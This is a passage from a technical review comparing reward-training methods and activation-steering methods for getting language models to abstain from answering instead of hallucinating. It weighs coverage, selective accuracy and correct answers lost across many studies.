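He and colleagues also measure how far selective accuracy falls short of the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%. A model that meets or exceeds every target scores 0, and one that never gives a correct answer scores 45 points. For RLCR, they withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the target. The results for the 30B model, in percentage points, were:

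| Test | Binary reward | RLCR | RLEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (science subjects) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 10.8 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | 26.5 | 27.0 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA, corrected version | 37.2 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| All eight tests, questions pooled | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

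The pooled figure of 0.1 hides poor results on the hard factual tests, because it also includes easy tests on which the model is nearly always right. On the hard tests the model misses its targets by a wide margin, so a user who asks for 90% accuracy on obscure facts won't get it.

RLEC's lead over RLCR also depends on how He and colleagues score a model that declines every question at some target. They count its accuracy there as zero. For the 4B models, the pooled shortfall was 1.3 points for RLEC and exactly 9.0 for RLCR. A model that declines everything at the 90% target and meets all the others has a shortfall of nine points, so the RLCR model probably never reported a confidence of 90% or more. When they scored each answer by its threshold, RLCR earned more than RLEC at 4B and less at 30B.

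At equal coverage, the two 30B models made about the same number of errors. RLEC was slightly better with all questions pooled, and RLCR was slightly better with the eight tests weighted equally. The two rewards are closely related, which makes the similar results less surprising. If a program answers whenever the confidence c is at least the threshold t, and scores each answer as RLEC does at the end of training, then twice the average score over all thresholds equals the RLCR reward. For example, a correct answer with 70% confidence earns 0.91 by either calculation.

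RLEC gives finer control over abstention than RLCR. The RLCR model reported its confidence only in steps of ten points, so a program could not separate answers at 71% from those at 79%. On competition mathematics, RLEC's abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the target increased by one point at a time, and kept rising up to a target of 95%, beyond the range used in training. At low targets, most of the answers it dropped were wrong.

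He and colleagues did not compare RLEC with a set of models trained separately for each penalty, so it is unclear whether a single model gives up more correct answers. They also ran training only once per setting and tested with the same prompt wording they used in training. Moon found that small changes in wording could alter abstention more than the threshold did, so the target may work less well if it is worded differently.

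### Requirements and transfer

All five methods need training questions with known answers, and a grader that can match a model's wording to them. They differ in what else they need:

| Method | How it judges difficulty | Extra work | Who sets the caution, and when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KARL | Whether any of 8 sampled responses is correct | A first training stage | Developer, before training |
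| TIAR | Share of sampled answers that are correct | Almost none | Developer, before training |
| AWA-RL | Success rate of an earlier model | Training that model and running it on every question | Developer, before training |
| RLCR | The model states a confidence | A program that withholds answers | User, for each question |
| RLEC | The model decides from the prompt | Random targets in training | User, for each question |

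KARL and TIAR need little extra computation for their estimates because GRPO already samples a group of responses, but eight responses give only a rough estimate. When Gao and colleagues reduced the group to four, KARL's accuracy on NaturalQuestions fell from 42.7% to 32.2%, because more groups contained no correct answer by chance. KARL also needs hard training questions. When they trained on questions the model already got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

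Gao and colleagues found that when a language model graded responses as correct, wrong or abstentions, training produced vague replies that could pass as either an answer or an admission of doubt. They now detect abstentions by matching fixed phrases and use the language model only to grade the remaining answers.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues point out a social harm of AWA-RL's reliance on an earlier model. Models often have less knowledge of minority cultures and less widely used languages, so this reward may teach an agent to refuse questions about them more often.

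KARL has the clearest evidence of gains outside the training domain. Gao and colleagues trained only on NaturalQuestions, then tested on biomedical questions from BioASQ. Llama trained with KARL got 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong, with 67% coverage. With the fixed ternary reward, it got 39.0% right and 4.0% wrong, with 43% coverage. KARL's extra answers were right about three times in four, a much higher rate than on NaturalQuestions. KARL also did less damage to other abilities. Llama's accuracy on BBH fell by 10.9 points after training with the ternary reward and by 1.8 points after KARL.

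AWA-RL's only test outside its training data is HotpotQA, which is similar to the two datasets it trained on. At γ = 0.2, wrong answers on HotpotQA fell from 32.3% to 21.9%, and correct answers rose by a percentage point. TIAR was tested only on datasets outside its training set, but its differences from the ternary reward are too small to count as gains.

RLEC did worst on the tests furthest from its training data. On SimpleQA, the larger model declined many more questions than a model trained with a binary reward, but the shortfall in the table implies that only about one in ten of its answers was right, whatever the target. It had become more cautious but no better at choosing which questions to answer. Its average score under the stated thresholds improved from −0.31 to −0.13, still below the 0 it would get by always abstaining.

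## Steering experiments: pushing a model towards abstention at inference

Steering could also make a model abstain more often without making it better at choosing when to abstain, because in its basic form it adds the same direction for every question. A steering study therefore has to report two abstention rates, one for questions the model should decline and one for questions it could have answered.

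### Two kinds of unanswerable question

Most steering studies use questions paired with a text that doesn't contain the answer. Lavi and colleagues used four question sets of this kind. One of them, RepLiQA, consists of documents on topics that appear nowhere on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. To decide whether to abstain, the model has to compare the question with the text.

A question about a stranger's birthday is different, because nothing in the prompt indicates that the model never learned the answer. The model has to detect that gap in its own memory.

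The two kinds can call for opposite responses. In one example from Lavi and colleagues, the question is when the NBA added the three-point line, and the passage is about a soccer league. The example is labeled "unanswerable" because the passage doesn't give the date, though many models probably know it. A model that abstains here follows its instructions but withholds a correct answer.

### The same push on every question

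Lavi and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. For each question set they computed candidate directions from 1,200 questions and picked one using 800 others, half of them answerable. They scaled the chosen direction to a length of one, multiplied it by α and added it at one layer and one position, just before the reply began. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each reply was an abstention. These are the average abstention rates at the two ends of the range they tried:

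| Steering strength (α) | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Steering clearly controls abstention, but at α = 2 the model declined to answer nearly every question, and its abstention rates on the two kinds of question differed by only 1.6 points. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 50.8% of questions at α = 2 and 58.7% at α = −2, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

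Over the whole range of α, steering was also hardly better than chance at choosing which answers to drop. If we took the model at α = −2 and dropped its answers at random until it abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, it would still answer 3.9% of the answerable ones. The model at α = 2 answered 4.8%.

The arithmetic of steering helps explain this. Each question has a score, which measures how far its activations point along the direction. Adding α times a direction of length one raises every question's score by exactly α. If the model abstained whenever the score passed some threshold, steering with α = 2 would have the same effect as lowering that threshold by 2. The model would decline more questions, but their order would stay the same. (The later layers also use information outside this score, so the equivalence is only approximate.)

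The score ranks the questions fairly well. When Lavi and colleagues left the activations alone and used the score as a detector, with a threshold chosen on the 800 questions, it flagged 83.6% of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma, and left most of the answerable ones unflagged. Strong steering loses this information because it pushes almost every question past the threshold. A milder α could well give a better balance than either end of the range.

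Their method of choosing the direction may add to the problem. They averaged each candidate direction's effect over all 800 questions, answerable or not, which favors a direction that makes the model abstain on every question over one that makes it abstain only on the unanswerable ones.

They didn't check whether the answers that the steered model still gave were correct, so we don't know how many correct answers it lost at most steering strengths. At α = 2 it must have lost nearly all of them, since it answered fewer than 5% of the answerable questions.

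The direction also worked as a detector on other kinds of question. On SelfAware, which includes matters of opinion and questions that science hasn't settled, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was 71% to 79% after the threshold was adjusted. On CREPE, a set of forum questions built on false assumptions, it was only 59% to 62%. The direction was not tested on ordinary facts that the model had failed to learn.

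### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety

A model may abstain because a question is ambiguous, because it lacks the knowledge, or because an answer would be harmful. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* tests whether one direction covers all three. The researchers built pairs of questions from a shared template, so that the two versions differ only in the part that should cause abstention:

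- For ambiguity, they removed a detail. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" loses its year, and several films then fit.
- For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, for example in a question about who wrote a certain novel.
- For safety, they swapped a harmful request for a harmless one.

They computed one direction per cause from 64 pairs and added it to Qwen3-4B, one layer at a time. They then measured abstention on 128 new pairs for each cause. A language model again judged only whether the reply was an abstention.

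In some of the middle layers, adding a direction at a strength of 16 raised abstention on the ambiguous questions and on those about invented things. It also raised abstention on the answerable questions for all three causes, as in the experiment by Lavi and colleagues. Subtracting a direction reduced abstention. Random directions had no clear effect, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result. At a strength of 32, more than a tenth of the replies broke down, for example into repeated words.

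The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. It was 0.19 for missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 for missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 for ambiguity and safety. For a random direction in this model, the similarity is typically within 0.02 of zero. The three directions are therefore related but mostly distinct.

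Even so, steering along a direction tied to one reason for abstaining can also change abstention for another reason. In one case, the researchers subtracted the safety direction and asked the model who plays a nonexistent character in the film *When We First Met*. Without steering, the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall the character, and it gave no name, but with steering it invented an actress.

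A small overlap is probably enough to produce this. Moving 16 units along the safety direction also moves the activations about 3 units (16 × 0.19) along the missing-knowledge direction, and the researchers saw noticeable effects from their directions at strengths as low as 2 to 4. This calculation is rough because they took the directions from slightly different layers.

Steering along the ambiguity direction also changed abstention on questions about invented things, but not refusals of harmful requests. Each of the other two directions affected all three kinds of abstention. The paper points out that a developer who subtracts the missing-knowledge direction to make a model abstain less on factual questions might therefore weaken its safety refusals as well.

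*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* also summarizes two other studies from 2026. Son and colleagues found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant component, which suggests more overlap than the cosines above indicate. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions across many categories of refusal, but steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. This fits the idea that steering mostly changes a general willingness to answer.

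Only one steering experiment in this section, the one with invented names, tests missing knowledge, and invented names are an easy case. A direction computed from them might not help with the obscure real things, such as minor artworks, that models got wrong in the HalluHard experiment.

### A gate built from sparse features

One remedy is a gate, which uses the model's activations to set how much of the direction to add. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) designed one for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and also tried it on text.

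The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, the main model in the study, each layer outputs 4,096 numbers, and the dictionary has 32,768 features. Because only a few features are active for any one input, a single feature often corresponds to something a person can recognize.

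To find features linked to abstention, Hasanov and colleagues took 5,000 answerable multiple-choice questions about pictures and made each one unanswerable in four ways. They paired the question with the wrong picture, asked about an object that wasn't there, added a false assumption or removed the correct option. "Unanswerable" was always one of the choices. They then compared cases where the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" with cases where it correctly answered an answerable question. They kept the three features most typical of abstaining and the three most typical of answering.

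The steering vector is the sum of the three abstention features' directions minus the sum of the other three. The gate multiplies it by

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

Here u is the average activation of the three abstention features at the end of the prompt. The threshold τ is halfway between the average u for abstentions and the average u for answers, and T is a quarter of the distance between them. For a typical question that the model should decline, (u − τ)/T is 2 and g is 0.88, so steering at α = 5 has a strength of about 4.4. For a typical answerable question, (u − τ)/T is −2 and g is 0.12, so the strength is about 0.6.

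So the gate can widen the gap between the two kinds of question, but only if the features respond to whatever makes a question unanswerable. Uniform steering shifts both kinds by the same amount.

### Correct answers lost with a gate

The table gives results for Hasanov and colleagues' gated steering. UNK-VQA and MM-UPD test LLaVA on pictures, and the other three sets test the smaller Qwen3.5-2B on mathematics. For the mathematics sets, Hasanov and colleagues chose the features using the unsolvable problems that Song and colleagues had built for their training study. The last column shows how many correct answers per hundred answerable questions the unsteered model would lose if it abstained at random often enough to decline as many unanswerable questions as the steered model.

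| Test | Correct on answerable questions (%) | Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) | Correct answers lost | Lost at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNK-VQA | 37.5 → 31.5 | 33.2 → 50.3 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 81.1 → 80.4 | 32.3 → 40.9 | 0.7 | 10.3 |
| MM-UPD, options don't fit the question | 78.8 → 77.9 | 65.3 → 77.4 | 0.9 | 27.5 |
| MM-UPD, question doesn't fit the picture | 76.3 → 75.1 | 78.1 → 84.6 | 1.2 | 22.6 |
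| MMLU-Math | 57.3 → 56.4 | 68.9 → 88.4 | 0.9 | 35.9 |
| UMWP | 80.9 → 74.3 | 54.2 → 80.2 | 6.6 | 45.9 |
| GSM8K | 75.7 → 77.0 | 89.9 → 95.9 | −1.3 (a gain) | 45.0 |

On most of these tests, the steered model abstained far more selectively than it would have at random. It was less selective on UNK-VQA, where it lost almost two-thirds as many correct answers as random abstention would have lost. The MM-UPD figures in the last column are approximate because that test repeats each question with the options in different orders.

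Hasanov and colleagues don't report a run with the gate switched off, so we can't tell how many correct answers the gate saved. Their search over settings included ungated versions, and the gated one came out best for each main configuration, which is some evidence that the gate helped. Lavi and colleagues' model declined 95.2% of answerable questions under strong uniform steering, but that result can't replace the missing run because their models, questions and steering strengths were all different.

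The strength of the vector, α, still matters with a gate. On UNK-VQA, raising α from 1 to 7 lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 35.7% to 29.5% and raised abstention on unanswerable ones from 38.1% to 54.4%. The gate therefore let through enough of the vector to lower accuracy with each increase in α.

The sparse dictionary may not have contributed much on that test. Hasanov and colleagues also applied the same recipe directly to the activations, without the dictionary. At α = 3, this version got 33.1% of the answerable questions right and abstained on 45.2% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 33.4% and 44.8% for the dictionary version. The dictionary did better on MM-UPD, where the main score counts a pair only if the model answers the sound version and abstains on the spoiled one. The averages were 44.4% with the dictionary and 40.3% without. But when they resampled the test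 questions, the dictionary version's score ranged from about 38% to 47%, so its lead is uncertain.

On UNK-VQA, simply instructing the model to abstain was much less selective than steering. It raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 93.8% but cut accuracy on answerable ones to 6.1%. Withholding low-confidence answers came closer to steering. With a filter based on its uncertainty over its next words, the model abstained on 49.8% of the unanswerable questions, nearly as many as with Dr. No, and answered 29.0% of the answerable ones correctly, 2.5 points below Dr. No.

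These filters sometimes did better than steering. When the correct option was missing, one of them passed 41.3% of the MM-UPD pairs, against 30.2% for Dr. No. In that case the picture and question still suggest an answer, and the problem appears only when the model checks the options. Hasanov and colleagues write that Dr. No achieved the best balance on all three mathematics sets, but four of the six filters did slightly better in their UMWP results.

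All of these questions are unanswerable because of something in the prompt, such as a mismatched picture or a contradictory mathematics problem. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine several facts from a text before it can tell that one is missing, a simple baseline beat Dr. No. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the gate reads the activations too early, before the model has worked through the steps. A fact the model never learned could cause a similar problem, but they didn't test that.

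### Reading the direction without adding it

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, train a small network to read the activations at three middle layers and add a vector whose direction and length vary with the input. They use it to make answers more accurate, not to make the model abstain. On a test of choosing the more plausible of two explanations, it raised accuracy from 50.8% to 72.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 77.5% to 82.4% for the 7B version.

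They then tried the method and two other ways of editing the activations on four sets of questions about supplied passages, using three model sizes. Accuracy on answerable questions rose in all 36 combinations, by 0.7 to 44 points. But a strong edit also stopped the model from abstaining on its own, so it answered questions whose passages didn't contain the answer.

Luo and colleagues restore abstention with a second component. They compute a fixed direction much as Lavi and colleagues did, but use it only to score the activations, without adding it to them. The system abstains if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. This raised the share of correct decisions (a right answer where the passage has one, an abstention where it doesn't) by 23 to 48 percentage points over the edited model alone.

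Reading the direction to decide when to abstain can preserve most of a model's correct answers. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 of the explanation problems, 100 of which they had made unanswerable by replacing the story with unrelated text. The unmodified model always picked an explanation and got 251 problems right. With the threshold alone, and no edit to the activations, it abstained on 100 problems and made 331 correct decisions, a net gain of 80. To reach that gain, it needed 80 correct abstentions plus one more for each correct answer it lost. Since it abstained only 100 times, it lost at most 10 of its 251 correct answers and abstained on at least 80 of the 100 unanswerable problems.

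That test makes the method look better than it is, because unrelated text is easy to detect. Luo and colleagues note that it can be detected from the activations by layer 11, before the model could have judged whether the evidence was sufficient. They also set the threshold so that the model would abstain on a quarter of the problems, which they knew was the right share.

On the passage questions, which have human labels, the direction correctly classified whether the passage was sufficient 82.5% of the time with the 7B model, compared with 71.3% for asking the model directly. A direction computed on one question set and used on another still averaged 80.2%. A version that learned the judgment through extra trained weights was right 91% of the time on its own question set but only 69% on the others, which was worse than asking directly. Lavi and colleagues found the same weakness in a trained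 classifier, which lost about 30% on new question sets, while their direction lost about 7%.

Editing and reading the same activations can interfere with each other. Luo and colleagues measured how often a sound context outscored a spoiled one on HellaSwag, which they hadn't used to compute the direction. For the 1.5B model, this rate fell from 91.9% to 83.6% when the editing network was running. Adding a second small network, which reconstructs the original activations from the edited ones, brought it back up to 88.8%. The second network needs no labels, since it trains only on the same inputs with the edit on and off.

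The complete system beat the unmodified model in 31 of the 36 combinations. With the paper's own editing network, the 7B model's share of correct decisions rose from 62.2% to 84.9% on RepLiQA, but only from 82.6% to 83.5% on SQuAD 2.0, and it fell from 50.8% to 50.4% on the full version of MuSiQue. Much of the unmodified model's MuSiQue score came from abstaining unprompted, which it stopped doing after the edit.

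## Training and steering compared at the same coverage

No published study seems to have trained a model with an abstention reward, steered the untrained version of the same model, and tested both on the same questions. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with prompting, supervised training and two other kinds of reinforcement learning. Hasanov and colleagues compared steering with prompting and with filters that withhold low-confidence answers, and Zhang and colleagues compared abstention training with such filters. Training and steering can therefore be compared only through a third method, and a filter suits this best because researchers can set its coverage.

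### SELECT and what followed it

*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) compares steering with training, but on a different task. Its benchmark, SELECT, tests whether a model can decline questions about a chosen topic and still answer questions about neighboring ones. If the topic is rivers, the model should also decline a question about the Nile but answer one about oceans. The benchmark uses 394 concepts and 156 combinations of concepts from a knowledge graph. The concepts are harmless so that the models' safety training interferes as little as possible.

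The comparison covered five methods across six models. Two of the methods were prompts. A third was conditional steering, which adds a refusal direction only when the activations resemble those for the chosen topic. The fourth was supervised fine-tuning on a mix of refusals and ordinary answers. The fifth followed the same fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one response in a pair over the other.

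Prompting and steering made the models decline questions on the chosen topic more often than fine-tuning did, by 4% to 19% on average. But on narrower topics, such as particular rivers, abstention rates dropped by 21% to 26% with prompting and steering, compared with 7% with supervised fine-tuning. This comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, because its training data included 20 questions about narrower topics for each concept. Vasisht and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every respect.

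We can learn little about hallucination from these results, because we can tell from a question's wording whether it is about rivers but not whether the model knows the answer.

Later work has come closer to comparing training and steering at the same coverage. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares steering with DPO on harmful requests. DPO left the models least vulnerable to attack in most settings, while two steering methods caused smaller changes in how often the models refused harmless requests. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) compares fine-tuning with a probe, a small classifier that decides when to abstain while the answering model stays frozen. Fine-tuning for abstention lost 140 of 5,626 originally correct answers on one set of images and 4 of 912 on another, where the probe lost none. The developer sets the probe by choosing what share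 of correct answers it may lose, such as none or 0.5%.

*Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang et al., 2026) targets questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Yang et al. sample several answers to each question to find out whether the model knows the answer, and compute steering vectors from the known and unknown groups. They then train part of a single layer to produce the steered activations, so the finished model doesn't need steering. They report about 30% to 40% less hallucination on several sets of short factual questions. This is a good sign for steering, but CASAL combines steering with training instead of comparing them, and a drop in hallucination alone doesn't show how much coverage fell.

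### Why coverage has to match

Here is an invented example. A model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. Two methods each halve the errors, but method X keeps 90% of the correct answers and method Y keeps only 60%:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Method X | 54 | 20 | 26 | 74% | 73% |
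| Method Y | 36 | 20 | 44 | 56% | 64% |

Both methods halve hallucinations, but 24 of Y's 44 abstentions replaced a correct answer, close to the 26 or so expected from abstaining at random. X is better even at Y's coverage. If X withheld another 18 answers at random to match Y, it would still have about 41 correct answers and 15 wrong ones.

The choice is harder when the method with fewer errors also gives fewer correct answers. If Y had made only 8 errors, its selective accuracy would be 82%, compared with X's 73%. But X might do just as well if it also answered only 44 questions, and we would have to run it at that coverage to find out. When comparing steering with reward training, we can match coverage by adjusting the steered model's α.

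### Abstention training against a filter

A method can remove an error by withholding the answer or by getting the question right. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

errors left = errors before − errors withheld − (errors corrected − correct answers broken)

A filter on an unchanged model can only withhold answers. Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights with TruthRL on three sets of factual questions, then set filters on the untrained models to the same coverage. The table shows one of the nine cases, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, with their error rates converted into answers per hundred questions:

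| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model, no filter | 60.2 | 39.8 | 0 |
| Untrained model with a filter | 56.6 | 16.1 | 27.3 |
| TruthRL | 60.9 | 11.8 | 27.3 |
| Binary reward, then a filter | 59.9 | 12.8 | 27.3 |

The filter in the second row uses semantic entropy. It samples ten more answers to each question and withholds the original answer when the samples differ too much in meaning. The filter in the last row is a probe on the model's activations.

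TruthRL withheld about 23.5 wrong answers and 3.8 right ones, and the semantic entropy filter withheld 23.7 and 3.6, so they were about equally good at choosing when to abstain. TruthRL made fewer errors because it answered better, correcting about 4.5 more answers than it made wrong. The other cases are similar. On average, 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld were wrong, compared with 84.6% for the filter.

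This led Zhang and colleagues to train for accuracy alone and add the filter afterwards, as in the last row. With a probe as the filter, this method had a lower error rate on answered questions than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. The advantage comes from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower, which I would call a tie.

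At the same coverage, two other training methods made more errors than a filter on the untrained model. With R-Tuning, 29.0% of answers were wrong, compared with 23.6% for the filter. With UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the advantage of abstentions much as TIAR does, 32.0% were wrong, compared with 24.6% for the filter.

The comparison slightly favors the untrained models because Zhang and colleagues left out every question on which any method gave a malformed reply, and most of those replies came from untrained models.

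*DeclineCraft* (2026) finds a similar pattern in models that answer using retrieved documents. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with Trust-Align raised its abstention on unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but its answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%, and it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Part of that loss occurs because Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory.

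The model from *Abstain-R1* (2026), which had supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, did much better. It abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, without that fine-tuning, matched the abstention rate and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones.

Steering needs to beat a filter. Hasanov and colleagues' gated steering was slightly better than a filter on one picture test, but worse than some filters when the correct option was missing and on the UMWP mathematics problems. If steering chooses which questions to answer about as well as a filter does, TruthRL should beat a steered untrained model, because its answers are also more accurate. Steering a model already trained for accuracy should roughly tie with TruthRL. This is a guess based on results from different models and kinds of question. A direct test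 would take fairly little compute. It would train one copy of a model with a binary reward and another with a ternary reward, then raise α on the first until its coverage matches the second's.

### Results across studies

The table collects results from studies that report both errors and correct answers. In the training rows, the first number in each pair is for the same training without an incentive to abstain. In the other rows, it is for the unmodified model. The last row comes from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which monitors a reasoning model's activations and intervenes with an instruction instead of a steering vector.

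| Method | Model | Task | Wrong answers (per 100) | Correct answers (per 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ternary reward (Wei and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Four factual sets, no documents | 63.3 → 20.5 | 36.7 → 31.0 |
| KARL | Llama-3.1-8B | NaturalQuestions | 43.7 → 16.7 | 56.3 → 42.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | Linked facts, with search | 43.6 → 27.9 | 55.2 → 52.9 |
| Error penalty of 1 (Mohamadi and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B | Competition mathematics | 11.4 → 6.3 | 88.5 → 87.6 |
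| Unanswerable training problems (Song and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | UMWP and GSM8K | 92 → 15* | 90 → 85* |
| Gated steering (Hasanov and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-2B | UMWP | 45.8 → 19.8* | 80.9 → 74.3* |
| Gated steering (Hasanov and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | UNK-VQA (pictures) | 66.8 → 49.7* | 37.5 → 31.5* |
| Monitoring and an instruction (*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | UMWP | 53.3 → 41.3* | 77.7 → 77.3* |

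Starred rows can't be compared with unstarred ones. In the unstarred rows, every question has an answer, and both columns are measured over all questions. In the starred rows, the wrong-answer column gives the number of replies per hundred unanswerable questions, and the correct-answer column gives the number of correct answers per hundred answerable questions.

How good a starred result is depends on the mix of questions. If half of all questions were unanswerable, gated steering on UMWP would remove 13 of these errors per hundred questions and lose 3.3 correct answers. If only one in twenty were unanswerable, it would remove 1.3 and lose 6.3. (Steering may also remove some wrong answers to answerable questions, which would improve both figures.)

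The unstarred rows can't be ranked against each other either, because the models end at different coverage (about 52%, 59%, 81% and 94%) and start with very different numbers of errors. The choice of baseline also matters, since KARL loses correct answers relative to binary training but gains some relative to the untrained model.

The three UMWP rows come closest to a direct comparison. The trained model and the steered model both end up abstaining on 80% to 85% of the unanswerable problems, and both lose 5 to 7 correct answers per hundred answerable problems. But the steered model already abstained on 54% of the unanswerable problems before steering, while the trained model abstained on 8% before training. Song and colleagues also measured the lost answers on GSM8K rather than UMWP.

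Some steering results on missing knowledge don't fit the table. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) steers a model so that it sounds as unsure as its sampled answers suggest it is. This cut confident hallucinations on short factual questions by 29.6% on average. Hedged wrong answers still count as errors in the table, so this figure doesn't measure a drop in errors. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), boosting 20 features linked to uncertainty turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know". The experiment boosted the features only on questions the model had got wrong, so it couldn't measure how many correct answers the method would lose in a deployed system, where no one knows in advance which answers are wrong.

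### Adjusting caution after training

Steering's clearest advantage over TruthRL is that α can be changed at any time. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and in eight of nine settings the three models' coverage differed by less than 5 points. In another test, coverage was nearly full when the reward was −1 for both abstentions and errors, and it dropped sharply when the abstention reward was raised to −0.9. Raising it further had little effect. This is probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the size of the gap between two rewards.

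A filter added to a TruthRL model can withhold more answers, but it can't recover an answer that the model never gave.

A trained confidence report removes most of steering's advantage here. RLCR and the always-answer training that Che and colleagues propose each produce one model whose caution a program can set after training, and RLEC takes its threshold from the prompt. A threshold is also easier to use than α. A calibrated confidence of 90% means that nine in ten such answers are right. α has no such meaning, so a developer has to find the right value by testing on labelled questions. Raising α can also change the answers that remain, while raising a threshold only removes answers.

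This only works if the confidence is accurate, and it often isn't on obscure facts, as RLEC's results on SimpleQA show. It can also become outdated when the model is trained further. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy training often weakened Llama's own confidence signals, though a probe refitted on the trained model stayed fairly stable. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* reports that the same probe procedure gave fewer correct abstentions after further training on answering, 61.9% against 67.9% when no loss of correct answers was allowed. Steering vectors presumably also need refitting after further training.

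### Side effects on other abilities

Strong steering can damage what a model knows. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuning a model on new facts raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Steering the fine-tuned model hard enough to return hallucination to its earlier level cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Steering during fine-tuning reduced hallucination just as much, with only a slight loss of new facts and little change on MMLU.

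*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* attributes such losses to steering every token. It proposes steering only the tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a learned boundary.

Even a selective steering vector can do net harm when errors are rare. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studies web agents, which sometimes refer to page elements that don't exist. Steering fixed 85.4% of these errors and broke 7% of the valid references. If one reference in ten were wrong, steering would fix about 8.5 of every hundred references and break 6.3. If fewer than about one in thirteen were wrong, it would break more than it fixed.

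Training has side effects too. The fixed ternary reward lowered Llama's accuracy on BBH far more than KARL did. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that fine-tuning a model to be more truthful can weaken its refusal of harmful requests, because truthfulness and refusal rely on some of the same components. Steering along the missing-knowledge direction carries a similar risk. Nobody seems to have measured the side effects of both steering and an abstention reward on the same model.

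### Transfer to new questions

Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence on transfer, because they compared several methods on the same models and question sets for judging whether a passage contains the answer. In all four models, a fixed direction transferred better than trained weights. On a new question set, the direction lost 2 to 3 points of accuracy, while methods that trained the judgment into the model's weights or into a network that edits the activations lost 13 to 25 points. For example, after training on RepLiQA, the version with changed weights was right 99.7% of the time on RepLiQA and 69.4% on SQuAD 2.0, while the direction scored 95.2% and 83.7%.

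The result favors reading a direction over adding it to steer the model, and the training was supervised. The study also set each threshold at the median score on the new question set. This works because exactly half of those questions were unanswerable, but in ordinary use nobody knows that share.

Added vectors seem to transfer less well. In the web-agent study, changing the prompt's format lowered the share of errors fixed by about 27 points, while the share of valid references broken stayed nearly the same. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering against extrinsic hallucination did almost nothing in Gemma-2-2B and the Qwen models, but two methods improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly half.

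Reward training also has a mixed record on transfer. KARL kept most of its gains on biomedical questions, but RLEC became more cautious on SimpleQA without getting better at choosing which questions to answer. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same question set each time, so their matched comparison doesn't measure transfer.

### Compute and access

Reinforcement learning takes far more compute than finding a steering direction. Each of Zhang and colleagues' training runs used eight A100 graphics processors, half of them for the grading model. A run made eight passes through 10,000 questions with five responses to each, which produced about 400,000 responses to grade. Their probe, a simple classifier fitted once on labelled answers, adds very little computation per question. A steering direction can be computed from as few as 64 pairs of questions. Yang et al. claim that CASAL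 needs about a thirtieth of the compute of the training methods they compare it with.

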